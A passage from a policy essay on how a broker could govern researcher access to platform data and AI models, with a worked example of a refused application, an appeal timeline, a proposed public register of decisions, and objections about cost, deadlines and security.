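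In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was making it unduly hard for researchers to get public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, reports that none of the X applicants in a tracker where researchers share their correspondence had obtained direct access, and some had faced repeated rounds of further questions. Researchers with bad experiences may be more likely to use the tracker, which would make X look worse than it is.

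In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access and faster vetting, followed by an external audit. The EU board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The fine may deter other platforms, but it did not compensate researchers who lost a year's work. A broker's remedies should go to the researchers first, as extra time on the model or money for salaries.

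### An independent intermediary

Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the national regulators as intermediaries between researchers and platforms. But these regulators have many other duties, and the Irish regulator handles most of the platforms. In 2022 a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, proposed a separate independent body to help review data requests. In Britain, Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that an expert group has outlined steps towards a more secure national framework for researchers.

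An intermediary could check documents, run one security review for every university, and turn a vague request into one that a platform can answer. GESIS already advises applicants. But an intermediary could also add another step before the regulator, which would still have to decide. It would save time only if the regulator normally accepted its findings on security and affiliation. For AI models, a broker could both do this work and choose the projects.

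### One refused application

Suppose two linguists at a Kenyan university and a freelance journalist want to know whether a chatbot helps fraudsters more readily in Kiswahili than in English. They ask a broker for 200,000 queries and for access to the model's internal activations. The deadlines below are in working days.

- **Day 5:** The staff notice a missing document and ask for it, instead of refusing the application weeks later.
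- **Day 30:** The broker approves the queries but refuses the activations, because the developer says they would expose trade secrets. It also excludes the journalist, who has no employer to answer for her. The linguists start on the queries.
- **Day 40:** The team appeals against both refusals.
- **Day 60:** Three people who took no part in the first decision rule on the appeal. An engineer bound by confidentiality has read the developer's written objection and found that it applies to only some of the model's layers, so the team may read the others. The university agrees to take responsibility for the journalist, and the panel admits her.
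- **Day 75:** The developer has to open the activations. It does so 20 days late, so the broker extends the project by 20 days and pays the team's extra costs out of a late fee set in the access agreement.

The appeal would be over by day 60, while the Irish regulator may take 80 working days to make a first decision. Approving part of the request on day 30 helps more than the appeal, because it lets the team start on its main question. If the panel had found the developer's objection sound, the team would still have had the queries and would know why it was refused the activations.

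### The public record

A refused team can't tell whether its experience is typical. This is the least that a broker should publish every three months:

| Entry | What the broker publishes | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Number by field, country and type of institution, with the share from newcomers | Groups that don't apply |
| Refusals | Number by reason: merit, security, lack of places, developer's objection, government restriction | Good proposals that fail for other reasons |
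| Waiting times | Median and slowest tenth, separately for the broker and each developer | Who causes delays |
| Developer objections | Number by developer and ground, and how many the broker accepted | A developer that objects to everything, or a broker that always gives in |
| Restrictions on publication | Number of deletions and delays, who asked and on what ground | Pressure on unwelcome findings |
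| Funding | Every source and its share, including free credits and computing | Dependence on one payer |

The wait for the slowest tenth of applications matters because a median can hide a serious problem. If 90 applicants wait 20 days and ten wait 200, the median is 20 days, even if all ten wanted to study the same developer's model.

Existing registers tend to cover only successful applicants. ICGC ARGO's *Who is using ICGC controlled data* (2026) lists every project currently approved to use the cancer genetics consortium's restricted data. Article 40 requires a public summary of each request that a regulator sends to a platform, but regulators send no request when they refuse an application. Outsiders know why the Irish regulator refused the TikTok study because Goanta and Iamnitchi chose to explain the refusal.

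### Objections

Written refusals and appeals would cost a broker little. Suppose it refuses 200 of 300 applications a year, spends three hours writing each refusal, and hears 50 appeals that take 25 hours each. That is 1,850 hours of work, or about $280,000 at $150 an hour, a little under 1% of a $30 million budget. The burden on applicants is a bigger worry. If every application needed a lawyer and a security officer, as Article 40 applications seem to, poorer universities would give up. Someone who only wants to send prompts to a public model should be able to apply with a short form.

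Developers will argue that the record could expose confidential plans. Counts of their objections by ground would rarely do so, but they might if only one team had asked to study an unreleased model. The broker could wait a year before publishing any breakdown that covers fewer than five applications. It should still report totals, because otherwise a developer could hide its objections by raising them about little-known models.

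Deadlines can make decisions worse. Staff who are about to miss one may refuse a proposal just to close the file, much as critics of drug regulation worry that the FDA's deadlines lead to rushed approvals. The broker also needs a rule for missed deadlines that doesn't reward delay. Applications to run ordinary queries could be approved automatically if the decision is late. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model without safeguards, so those applications should go straight to the appeal panel instead. The broker should also publish the number of late decisions.

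Published reasons could also help a spy learn exactly which security check failed and prepare better for the next attempt. Applicants who fail on security should therefore learn only the general ground, and a reviewer with the right clearance should be able to see the full reasons on appeal. Reasons about scientific merit pose little of this risk, and applicants who revise their proposals in response will often improve the study. But a detailed public refusal would let rivals copy an idea or a developer identify its critics, so the broker should send these reasons in full to the applicants and let them decide whether to publish.
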